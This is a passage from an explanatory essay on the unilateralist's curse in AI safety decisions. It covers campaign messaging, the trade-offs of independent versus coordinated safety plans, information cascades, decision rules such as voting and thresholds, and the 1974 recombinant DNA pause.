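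Hinton has given a range of 10% to 50% for the chance that AI destroys humanity, while Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Either estimate would justify a great deal of caution, even though the gap between them may sound like a reason to wait for better evidence. Disagreement about remedies is more serious when one side's advice undoes the other's, as in the dispute over whether careful companies should stop or keep their lead. Campaigners would therefore do well to explain which kind of disagreement they are having.

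### One message or several?

A common message is easier to remember and gives opponents fewer disagreements to exploit. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises radical and moderate groups to emphasise what they agree on, so that the radicals' publicity also helps the moderates. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an attempt at this. Its supporters include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main federation of trade unions), the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and Pause AI. A legislator who distrusts one of these groups would find it hard to dismiss the declaration as that group's work alone.

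However, different audiences respond to different messages. Bannon and Goldberg can praise the same book, but they have different followers. The call for pacing was received differently among American executives than in China, where it was labelled a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The argument over MIRI's film is also partly about audiences. The critic rcc supported an appeal to emotion but complained that this one never connects superintelligence to extinction, so it only persuades people that extinction is bad. Biddulph answered that people who like intellectual arguments already have plenty, and that many others need to feel something before they will listen to an explanation. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people care.

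Suppose the public is split into two equal groups. One message persuades 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and another message does the reverse. Using only one message persuades 25% of the public. If each group hears only the message that suits it, 40% are persuaded. But people may hear both messages and notice that they conflict. If this puts off more than 37.5% of those who would otherwise have been persuaded, a single message does better. Two messages that give different reasons for the same request would probably put off far fewer people than two that make opposite requests.

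Honesty limits how far people can coordinate their messages. Someone who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but publicly asks only for better testing because it sounds more reasonable, misleads listeners about the danger. Officials might then write rules suited to a much smaller risk. If the speaker's real opinion came out later, it would also support the accusation that people who warn about AI have a hidden agenda.

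A message that a group has agreed on also carries less information than separate messages from its members. If ten scientists study the problem separately and each writes a warning, a listener has ten judgements to consider, but if they first settle on a shared text, the listener learns only what all ten were willing to sign. The survey of 1,580 researchers is persuasive partly because nobody told them what to answer.

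Candour can also waste an opportunity. A speaker who tells a sceptical committee that everyone will die may lose its attention before reaching a modest proposal that it would have accepted. Speakers don't have to say everything they believe every time they speak, and choosing what to emphasise is not lying as long as it doesn't mislead the audience about the speaker's opinion.

The 2023 sentence met both demands. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who put it at 80% could both sign it sincerely, then say in their own words what they thought should follow. Its weakness was that it left all the practical questions open, which a bill can't do because it has to ban something, slow it down or leave it alone.

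Groups that want different bills can reduce the damage by telling legislators their second choices. In the example of the 60 legislators, the supporters of a ban and of pacing could keep arguing for their own bills but say they would vote for inspections if their own bills failed. Inspections would then pass with 60 votes. Some supporters of a ban would refuse because they expect a weak law to make people feel that the problem is solved. A shared slogan would only hide this political disagreement.

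## What does independent experimentation gain?

People who disagree about how to make AI safe will try different plans, and one of those plans may work. If everyone follows a single plan, success depends on that plan being right.

### Five plans or one?

Suppose five groups pursue independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. But if each plan also has a 5% chance of doing grave harm to everyone, the chance of harm rises from 5% with one plan to 23% with five.

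Compared with a single plan, the five add about 47 percentage points to the chance of success and 18 to the chance of harm. They are the better choice only if the harm is less than about 2.7 times as bad as success is good. This assumes that successes after the first add no benefit and disasters after the first add no harm. If each disaster added the same harm, the limit would be about 2.4.

Trying two or three plans may be better than trying one or five. Each extra plan adds almost as much risk as the one before, but it adds less to the chance of success because an earlier plan may already have worked. If the harm is 2.5 times as bad as success is good, three plans are best. If it is more than 4 times as bad, even a single plan isn't worth trying.

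| Chance that each plan succeeds | Chance that each plan does grave harm | At least one of five succeeds | At least one of five does harm | Five plans beat one if the harm is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 67% | 23% | 2.7 times as bad |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 23% | 1 times as bad |
| 80% | 5% | 99.97% | 23% | 1.1 times as bad |
| 20% | 1% | 67% | 5% | 12 times as bad |
| 20% | 0.1% | 67% | 0.5% | 118 times as bad |

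Extra plans help most when each has a moderate chance of success. If the chance is very low, five plans will probably all fail, and if it is very high, the first plan is probably enough.

Real plans are seldom fully independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five have the same outcome, perhaps because they rest on the same theory, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of at least one success falls from 67% to 44%, and the chance of harm from 23% to 14%. The extra success and the extra harm both halve, so the limit stays at 2.7.

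The limit changes when the successes are more closely linked than the harms, or the reverse. Five laboratories might all rely on the same safety technique while each guards its own dangerous model. If there is an 80% chance that the technique works for all of them or for none, but their accidents remain independent, five laboratories beat one only if the harm is less than about half as bad as success is good. If they instead tried five different techniques in one shared, well-guarded facility, their successes would be independent and their accidents linked. With the same 80% applied to accidents, five would beat one as long as the harm was less than about 13 times as bad as success is good. Frontier developers read the same research, hire from one another and keep separate copies of their models, so they are probably closer to the first arrangement.

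### Can groups learn more by communicating less?

In practice, groups also watch one another and drop plans that seem to be failing, so they may all abandon a good plan too early.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers and a new treatment. They put the chance that it beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get slightly disappointing results, which has a 16% chance of happening. When all four share their results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46% and the others' fall below that. All four then use the old treatment, which is already well understood, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover that it is better.

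If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56%. She would have run another test and might have discovered the mistake.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes. In some, each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours in a ring, and in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but took much longer. In a ring, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few researchers, so others keep testing the treatment.

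He also tried adding to the ring a researcher whose results everyone could see. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who devised the underlying model, called such researchers a "royal family". If that researcher gets unlucky results, they mislead the whole group. This arrangement did worse than the plain ring but better than the fully connected group, so making everyone equally prominent does not solve the problem.

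Zollman's finding is real, but it holds only in a narrow range of cases. In his simulations the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that would take about two million patients to detect by the usual statistical standards. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other figures. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time and vanished when it worked 52.5% of the time.

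Larger groups also gain little from isolation. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, the fully connected group found the better one in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options they compare are almost equally good.

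A wrong choice between such similar options may also do little harm. In Zollman's original case, the worse treatment fails one more patient in a thousand than the better one.

Some questions in AI safety may fall within this narrow range, because few people work on them and the evidence is thin. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than keeping people uninformed. A group can require more data before it gives up on an idea, or rely on a few stubborn members to keep testing it, while everyone still sees all the results.

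### The hare, the tortoise and the experiments

Choosing between two treatments is simpler than most research, where there may be thousands of possible solutions. Many are dead ends, where every small change makes the solution worse even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated people searching for solutions to a problem, with the less successful copying the more successful. Well-connected groups improved quickly, then got stuck because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution. Poorly connected groups improved more slowly but eventually overtook them.

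Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result with real people. In 256 online experiments with groups of 16, the well-connected groups did better.

One explanation is that people copy in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 and found that poorly connected groups did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, while well-connected groups did better when people copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution spreads new ideas more slowly, which leaves time to explore. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have copied this way, because they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three others already shared.

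A later experiment supports the view that groups eventually find better solutions when their members see less of each other's work. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), 180 data scientists competed to build statistical models, for example to predict a company's weekly sales. In each of eight trials, members of one group could see everybody's work, while members of another could see only the work of four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69% better. By the fifteenth and last round, the poorly connected group was ahead in all eight trials, and its best solution was on average 20% better. Both kinds of group spent the same share of time exploring, but the poorly connected ones explored more varied ideas.

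The design encouraged people to copy the leaders. Members of the well-connected groups saw a board with the four best scores, and anyone who tried something worse automatically went back to their previous solution. According to Barkoczi and Galesic, poorly connected groups should do better under these conditions. The results might differ in research where people tolerate temporary failures.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulates people with different skills who can either copy their contacts or ask them to suggest a next step. Well-connected groups did best when members mostly asked for suggestions, while poorly connected groups did best when members mostly copied. On hard problems, groups that only copied found worse solutions than the same people would have found working alone.

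If nobody copies, the best solution stays with the person who found it. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups without communication found the best solution in 44.1% of trials, compared with 33.3% for groups in full contact. But the average performance of the groups without communication stayed low, because members could not learn from whoever had succeeded. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, more collaboration and less copying also left the weakest member further behind.

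The right amount of contact depends on whose performance matters. If the aim is to find a way to make AI safe, a single success may be enough, so people should protect unusual approaches for a while. If every developer has to use the method, the weakest developer's performance matters most, so the method must spread. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group could do both by collaborating first and copying later. *Group problem solving*, another simulation study, suggests dividing people into partly isolated groups.

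Somebody has to decide when to stop exploring. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that measures to keep research varied can also delay agreement on a theory that works. If developers need a safety method within a year, that agreement may come too late.

### How deference destroys evidence

In the network models, people share at least some of their results. Often they see only what others decide.

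*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how informational cascades can lead sensible people into a shared mistake. In a cascade, a person sees what earlier people did and has good reason to do the same, whatever their own information suggests.

For example, suppose foundations decide one after another whether to fund a research project. The project is good, but they start out thinking it equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private report that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier decisions, but not the reports behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

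The first foundation follows its report, so it has a 30% chance of rejecting the project. If it does, the second foundation also rejects the project when its own report is unfavourable. When its report is favourable, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. After a rejection by the first foundation, the second therefore rejects the project with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%.

Now a third foundation sees two rejections. Even if its own report is favourable, it should put the chance that the project is good at only about 43%, so it rejects the project too. It would have done so with any report, so the fourth foundation learns nothing from its decision and faces the same choice, as does every foundation after that.

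The chance that the line starts with two rejections is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. There is a 21% chance that the first two foundations make opposite decisions, which cancel out and leave the third in the same position as the first. Over a long line, the chance of a cascade against the good project is therefore 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 25%. That is hardly better than the 30% chance that one foundation deciding alone would reject it. If 25 foundations pooled their reports and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

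To an outsider, a hundred rejections look like overwhelming agreement. If the cascade began at once, only the first two depended on anybody's report.

In a unilateralist situation, other people's restraint is informative only if they formed their own opinions, which some of the groups that withheld their versions of GPT-2 may not have done. If everyone made a habit of holding back because others had, a crowd's restraint might reflect the judgement of one or two people.

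Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. If someone published one more favourable report, as accurate as the private ones, the next foundation with a favourable report of its own would fund the project, even after a hundred rejections. A dissenter who publishes evidence, as Ellsberg did, can therefore help more than one who only acts differently.

Independence at the start helps too. If the first nine foundations decided without seeing one another's decisions, and all later ones followed their majority, the later ones would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

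*Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field by Zollman (2025), reports that laboratory groups waste information much as the theory predicts. But people sometimes trust their own information when, under the theory, they should follow the crowd, and those who choose after them can learn from that. The theory also assumes that nobody receives overwhelming evidence. If someone occasionally does, they can break the cascade, and a long enough line of people will eventually get the answer right. This helps little if a decision has to be made this year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), still lists a complete halt to learning among the possible results.

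Zollman's four researchers did worse by sharing their results because they had to keep gathering evidence, and bad news can make researchers stop. The foundations don't have this problem because their reports already exist, so they would do better by sharing them.

### Protection against a planner's mistakes

A single body in charge can still pursue several plans. A public agency could fund five different approaches to AI safety and forbid the riskiest, much as the US Air Force could order competing prototypes. That would keep much of the benefit of experimentation with less danger. But the agency would fund only approaches that its own experts recognised as promising, so an idea they misunderstood would get no support.

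The agency might also make the same mistake for everyone. Suppose anybody who chooses a safety method has a 10% chance of choosing a flawed one. If the agency chooses for five developers, there is a 10% chance that all five use a flawed method. If they choose independently, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Independent choice is much safer if one sound method is enough, because the other developers can copy it, but more dangerous if one flawed system can harm everybody.

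Research on networks gives some support to both sides. Zollman's survey reports experiments in which a group's estimate leaned towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, whether or not those guesses were right. But in models where some people are known to judge better than others, groups do best when the better judges have the most influence. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* also finds advantages in central communication, but only where information flows in both directions, so an agency that issued instructions without receiving information back would not gain them.

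Bad intentions are a separate danger. Suppose one body controls all advanced AI, and each year there is a 2% chance that people who would abuse its power take it over. The chance that this happens within twenty years is about one in three. If five bodies each run the same risk independently, the chance that abusers take over all five in that time is only 0.4%, but the chance that they take over at least one is 87%.

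Dividing power protects people as long as the others can restrain a body that goes wrong. It fails if a single advanced system could overpower the rest. It also offers little protection if all five bodies are companies in one country, whose government could seize them together.

Central control may be irreversible, because a body strong enough to stop everyone else's dangerous AI might also be strong enough to prevent its own abolition. Anyone who favors joint control because some mistakes are permanent should consider that creating such a body could be one of them.

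### What decides the balance

Independent experiments become much more attractive when people can undo harm. If they could repair nine tenths of the damage in the original example, five plans would beat one even if the initial harm were up to 27 times as large as the benefit of success. Most research, software and local laws are reversible enough for this to matter, but published model weights and released viruses are not.

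The size of the worst outcome can outweigh everything else. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, five plans beat one only if each has less than about a 1 in 850 chance of causing it. Nobody can estimate such chances reliably for a new technology, and two competent experts could easily differ tenfold. As the earlier table shows, if the chance is 0.1%, five plans beat one until the disaster is 118 times as bad as success is good, but if the chance is 1%, the limit is only 12 times. People who want to try many things at once therefore need a reason to believe that the possible damage is limited, such as a small scale or a good barrier, and not just a low estimate of the risk.

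Fast feedback lets people try plans one after another. If the five groups take turns and stop after the first success or disaster, they have a 62% chance of success and a 16% chance of harm, compared with 67% and 23% if they all start together. Because each attempt happens only if it is still needed, trying up to five plans is worthwhile whenever trying one is, which is true as long as harm is at most 4 times as bad as success is good. However, taking turns requires some coordination, and it is slow if each plan needs years to show a result. It also works less well when benefits appear before harms. A new product can attract millions of users in a month, and rivals may copy it long before anyone discovers the damage it does.

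Independent judgement improves a group's information but also strengthens the unilateralist's curse. To keep the benefit and avoid the danger, one commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* proposes the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should develop their own views of the world but combine many such views before taking important actions. The commenter supports this with an idea from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that agreement among people who usually disagree deserves extra confidence.

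The rule suits irreversible actions, where a wrong choice does the most harm. If it applied to every action, it would prevent the small trials that give people something to disagree about, since many ideas can only be shown to work by trying them. It may also weaken the thinking it is meant to protect, because people who can never act on their own conclusions have less reason to work them out carefully.

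## What rules could an individual follow to avoid the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for people who act for the common good in a unilateralist situation. They say each person should reduce their "likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group could be expected, in advance, to act neither too often nor too rarely.

A group that follows the principle of conformity will still make mistakes, as one person deciding alone would, but having more members will no longer make it more likely to act. The name is slightly misleading. The principle doesn't require anyone to change their opinion, and it favours action in spoiler cases, where any one member can block the group, because a lone objector should become less ready to use a veto.

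There are three ways to comply: people can share what they know, correct their own estimates for the curse, or let someone else decide.

### Sharing information

Suppose five people consider the harmful project from the earlier examples, with V* = −1. If each acts on their own estimate, the project goes ahead 58% of the time. If they average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, it goes ahead about 1% of the time. Under the same averaging rule, a good project with V* = +1 goes ahead 99% of the time.

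Conversation can also reveal why the estimates differ. One person may have read a study or thought of a misuse that the others missed. Connor Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 after hearing a new argument, though he learned nothing new about the model.

But people can't consult others they can't identify, and a laboratory with a secret discovery may not know who else has made it. Sharing information can also be the act in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build a weapon or a defence. A scientist who wants an outsider's opinion may have to explain how the virus changed, which is what the other scientists want to keep secret.

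Everyone who learns the secret can also publish it. If five scientists consult five outsiders, and all ten follow their independent judgement, the chance that someone publishes a discovery with V* = −1 rises from 58% to 82%. The scientists can reduce this danger by describing the kind of discovery without the method, but the advice they get will be less accurate.

### Why full discussion may not end a disagreement

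A theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) suggests that honest people should eventually agree. Aumann proved that if two people hold the same beliefs before seeing any evidence, and their later estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

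In his example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They may have to announce several revised estimates, but the theorem implies that they will eventually agree.

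In reality, as Aumann noted, people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. They may have started with different beliefs, or each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. A company with a product to sell might announce a more favourable estimate than it holds. The theorem covers only probabilities, so it can't settle disputes about values, such as the one over gene drives.

### Correcting one's own estimate

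Careful bidders at an auction offer less than their estimate of an object's value, which economists call bid shading. People who can't communicate can allow for the curse in the same way, by asking what the project is probably worth if their estimate is the highest or, in a spoiler case, the lowest.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a threshold. They assume that the true values of possible projects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors. Everyone acts only if their own estimate is above a threshold T. For a project of value V, the expected result is

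V × [1 − F(T − V)^N]

which is the value of the project multiplied by the chance that at least one of N people acts. The best threshold gives the highest average result over all possible values of V. It is zero for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same formula gives about 1.1 for five people and 1.8 for twenty.

Suppose one of two people estimates a project's value at exactly 0.54. Most projects are worth less than that, so from her estimate alone, she should expect a true value of only 0.27. But her decision matters only if the other person doesn't act, which means the other estimate is below 0.54. Once she allows for that, the project's expected value falls to zero. She should go ahead if her estimate is any higher.

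Such a rule is stable among people who share a goal. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that if identical people all follow their best shared strategy, none can improve the expected result by being the only one to switch. He noted that they might do better with different roles, but they would have to agree on them first.

To calculate the threshold, a person needs to know how many others could act, how large people's errors usually are, whether the errors are independent, and how valuable such projects tend to be. They also need to know what rule the others follow. In the two-person case, if the other person acts on any positive estimate, their inaction is stronger evidence against the project, and the best threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.84. If the other person would never act, whatever their estimate, their inaction is no evidence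 about the project, and the threshold falls to zero.

Few people will know all this, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the full calculation will usually be infeasible. A rough version is still useful. The more people who could have acted and chose not to, the stronger the case someone should require before acting.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful about careful reasoning, and argues that people can benefit from it without having the same starting beliefs. In its example of scientists with a risky paper, the chance that careful reasoners publish a harmful one levels off at about 42% as the number of scientists grows. That is far better than if they all acted on their first opinion, but still poor.

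Most people find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested it with a jar of ten red and blue balls. In each round, two computers saw the colour of one ball drawn at random. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability the participant knew. The participant then cast the third vote without seeing the ball or the other votes, and won $2 if the majority vote matched the ball's colour.

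The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue. So the best choice was always to vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls were red. After several rounds without feedback, 79% of participants failed to vote this way, and half still failed when they got detailed feedback.

Other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. Yet when those who had succeeded played the original version, 79% failed. People seldom learned from a disagreement they had to imagine, even when they could learn from one they saw. Telling a scientist that four other groups have held back may therefore work better than asking her to imagine being the most optimistic of five.

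Excessive eagerness does not fully explain such mistakes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists average bids from experiments by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers should have considered what a seller's acceptance implied. In a version where ignoring this leads to high bids, buyers offered 3.78 on average, compared with a rational bid of about 3. In a version where it leads to low bids, they offered 0.74 instead of about 1. Where it made no difference, they offered 2.03, and the rational bid was 2. The low bids suggest that people who hold a veto may make a similar mistake and block too much.

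### Letting someone else decide

Under a deference norm, a person lets a group, an institution or a designated person decide, even if they privately disagree. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". If people keep and state their own opinions, the group can still draw on independent judgements, which it would lose in an informational cascade.

In the simplest example, the tallest person able to carry out a project decides for everyone whether it goes ahead. This removes the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism. It doesn't protect the group from the tallest person's own mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it. A real group could instead choose someone for their competence, but it shouldn't choose the person keenest on the project, because then the most optimistic member would decide.

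People can also defer to existing laws and customs. Some people thought that two studies from the early 2000s could help others make biological weapons. Afterwards, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but it may have helped. National laws are less useful for a global risk, because the country that views an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Institutions can also be biased.

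Where no suitable institution exists, people can call for a majority vote, accept the result and encourage others to do the same. They can also agree on a different procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

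If people can't communicate, they can imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority would approve. When the decision is whether to publish a dangerous secret, they also have to imagine that the voters already know it. The HIV scientists, for example, could ask whether people who understood the discovery would want it published in the real world, where it is still secret.

It can be rational to follow a rule even when one is convinced that it gives the wrong answer. Bostrom and colleagues compare their proposal to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that people should accept an authority if they would act on the right reasons more often by following it than by relying on their own judgement. In the example of five people, the majority is right more often than any one member, so someone who cares about results has a good reason to follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

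### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to five people with independent errors. The last column gives the average result over the whole range of projects that Bostrom and colleagues assume, as a share of what the group would achieve if it always knew a project's true value.

| Rule | Harmful project (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V* = +1) goes ahead | Share of the best possible result |
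|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 53% |
| A designated person decides | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Anyone may act if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Letting anyone act allows bad projects as often as requiring everyone to agree blocks equally good ones, so the two rules do equally badly overall. Choosing one ordinary member to decide is better than either. The private threshold does better still, without any communication, but only if people know roughly how many others could act. If the five think there are only two of them and use a threshold of 0.54, the harmful project goes ahead 27% of the time instead of 11%.

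A majority vote loses much of its advantage when people make the same mistakes. A good enough expert can also do better than a vote. If the person designated to decide makes errors half the usual size, the harmful project goes ahead 2% of the time and the good one goes ahead 98% of the time.

### Who gets a vote?

The simplest electorate is everyone able to carry out the project, and Bostrom and colleagues note that this group is often fairly easy to identify. But it leaves out people who rejected the idea early, and it can also be unfair. If two of the three people able to carry out a project favour it, a vote among the three would approve it even if nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful.

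Who should vote depends partly on what the vote is for. If the aim is an accurate judgement, the group should add informed people who think independently, whether or not they could take the action themselves. If the aim is a fair decision, the people affected should have a say even if they can't assess the technical details. They can still judge how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Neither way of choosing voters works well if they need information that is too dangerous to share with them.

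Another difficulty is a member who wants to vote but won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries considering a project to alter the climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the others decide. Excluding it seems fair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom. The threat of exclusion might also persuade it to cooperate.

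Excluding the fifth country from the vote wouldn't by itself make the project less likely. If V* = −1 and approval takes at least three votes, the project has a 17% chance of going ahead whether or not that country votes. The chance would be 3% if all five countries accepted the result and 58% if none did, so deference can be worthwhile even when not everyone cooperates.

### When people misread the situation

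None of these rules helps a person who doesn't realise that others could have acted. A warning sign is that many specialists could easily take an irreversible action, but nobody has.

A person who demands stronger evidence may pass up a good project that nobody else has thought of. If the project has V* = +1, they will carry it out only 50% of the time with a threshold of 1, compared with 84% if they trusted their own estimate. They should therefore try to find out whether anyone else has considered the idea before raising their threshold.

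People can also misjudge what others think. Bostrom and colleagues expect that imagining a vote would reduce the curse somewhat even if people predict the result inaccurately, provided that the most enthusiastic people realise they are unusually optimistic. But predicting a vote can create another unilateralist situation. Suppose a majority opposes a project, and each of five people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly predicting that it would approve. If anyone who predicts approval goes ahead, there is a 41% chance that at least one person will.

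A safer rule lets a person act only if they favour the project and expect a majority to agree. If misjudging the project is unrelated to misjudging others' views, the harmful project has only an 8% chance of going ahead. But people who like an idea may overestimate how many others like it. If they always expect others to agree, the imagined vote has no effect and the chance is 58% again. An imagined vote works best when people have evidence of others' views, such as a survey or those people's past decisions.

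### Can people use the idea to silence dissent?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people invoke the curse "especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something". An organisation that wants to avoid embarrassment could call a critic a unilateralist without showing that the criticism does any harm. The essay calls for people to argue about specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule. This is reasonable whenever they can describe the harm safely.

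The same rule also limits censors. Davis (2020) points out in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that one person who can block something for a whole group may also be mistaken. If each of five moderators can delete a post on their own, they will delete too many worthwhile ones, and a vote would work better.

Better cooperation within a group can harm everyone outside it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses who could each destroy their cartel by leaving it. Bosses who sincerely believe they serve the common good might follow the principle of conformity, which would help keep the cartel together. Anyone asked to follow the principle should therefore consider whether their silence would benefit the group at other people's expense.

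### A researcher with a risky result

Suppose a university researcher discovers a cheap way to retrain open AI models to be much better at finding flaws in software. Publishing the method would help people who repair software, but also people who attack it. She estimates the overall value of publishing at +0.7, where 1 is the typical error in such estimates. If nobody else had the method, she would publish it.

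But any group that discovers the method could publish it, and nobody could take it back. A journal might screen her paper, but no regulator would control who used the method once it was published. Armstrong's advice to technology companies in such cases also suits a researcher. She should not rely on her naive first judgement, though this does not mean that she should never go ahead.

Hints in other people's work suggest that four other groups have found the method, and none has published it. With five groups the threshold is about 1.1, so her estimate of 0.7 is too low to justify publishing. But if three of the other groups are companies that keep all their methods secret for commercial reasons, their silence isn't evidence about the danger. Only the fourth group's silence then counts, so the threshold falls to 0.54 and she could publish.

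She can't tell why the groups are silent, so she asks two people for advice. One works in software security, and the other usually disagrees with her about how open research should be. She explains what the retrained models can do, but not how to retrain them. Each writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's.

A researcher with a sensitive result can get much of the benefit of consultation from two advisers. If everyone's errors are independent and similar in size, averaging her estimate with theirs reduces the typical error by 42%. Nineteen advisers would reduce it by 78%, but if each has a 1% chance of leaking the result, the chance of a leak would rise from 2% with two advisers to 17%.

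Suppose the advisers' estimates are −0.3 and −0.7. Her estimate and theirs then average −0.1, so she doesn't publish. If the average had been +0.7, she could have published even if all four groups had considered the question carefully and each used a threshold of 1.1. Three independent estimates that average 0.7 are much stronger evidence than a single estimate of 0.7.

She can use the method herself to find flaws and report them privately to the people who maintain the software. She also plans to reconsider in six months, or sooner if another group publishes. Waiting has a downside, but she can still publish later, and she could never withdraw the method once it was published. Meanwhile, she is free to argue in public that her field is too secretive.

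Her decision would be different if she worked for an AI company and discovered its managers were hiding a model's dangerous skills from the government. Her colleagues' silence would be weak evidence that she should stay silent, since they might be protecting their jobs. Many of the people in danger would be outside the company and would probably want her to speak. She could also tell a regulator about the skills without publishing instructions for using them, so the curse would give her little reason to keep quiet.

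## Which forms of consultation between AI actors exist, and do they work?

A researcher who asks two colleagues about a risky result has to find suitable people, persuade them to help, and decide for herself whether to follow their advice. An institution can settle these matters in advance for a whole field. How well the institution works depends on who takes part, whether anyone can check that members comply, what happens to those who refuse, and whether a single member can block or wreck it.

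### The pause on recombinant DNA

The 1974 pause in genetics covered fewer experiments than people often remember. In July of that year the biochemist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, make them produce toxins, or combine their DNA with that of animal viruses. The usual laboratory bacterium, E. coli, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread.

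Nobody could enforce the request, but no laboratory is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its money.

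The circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and they lost little by waiting seven months. Berg later observed that most of the scientists worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now work for companies. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified under the rules. It then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version.

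People who lived near the laboratories had little say at Asilomar. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on a short pause and keep it. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm, or whether the scientists would have kept one that delayed their work by years.

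### Journals that screen papers

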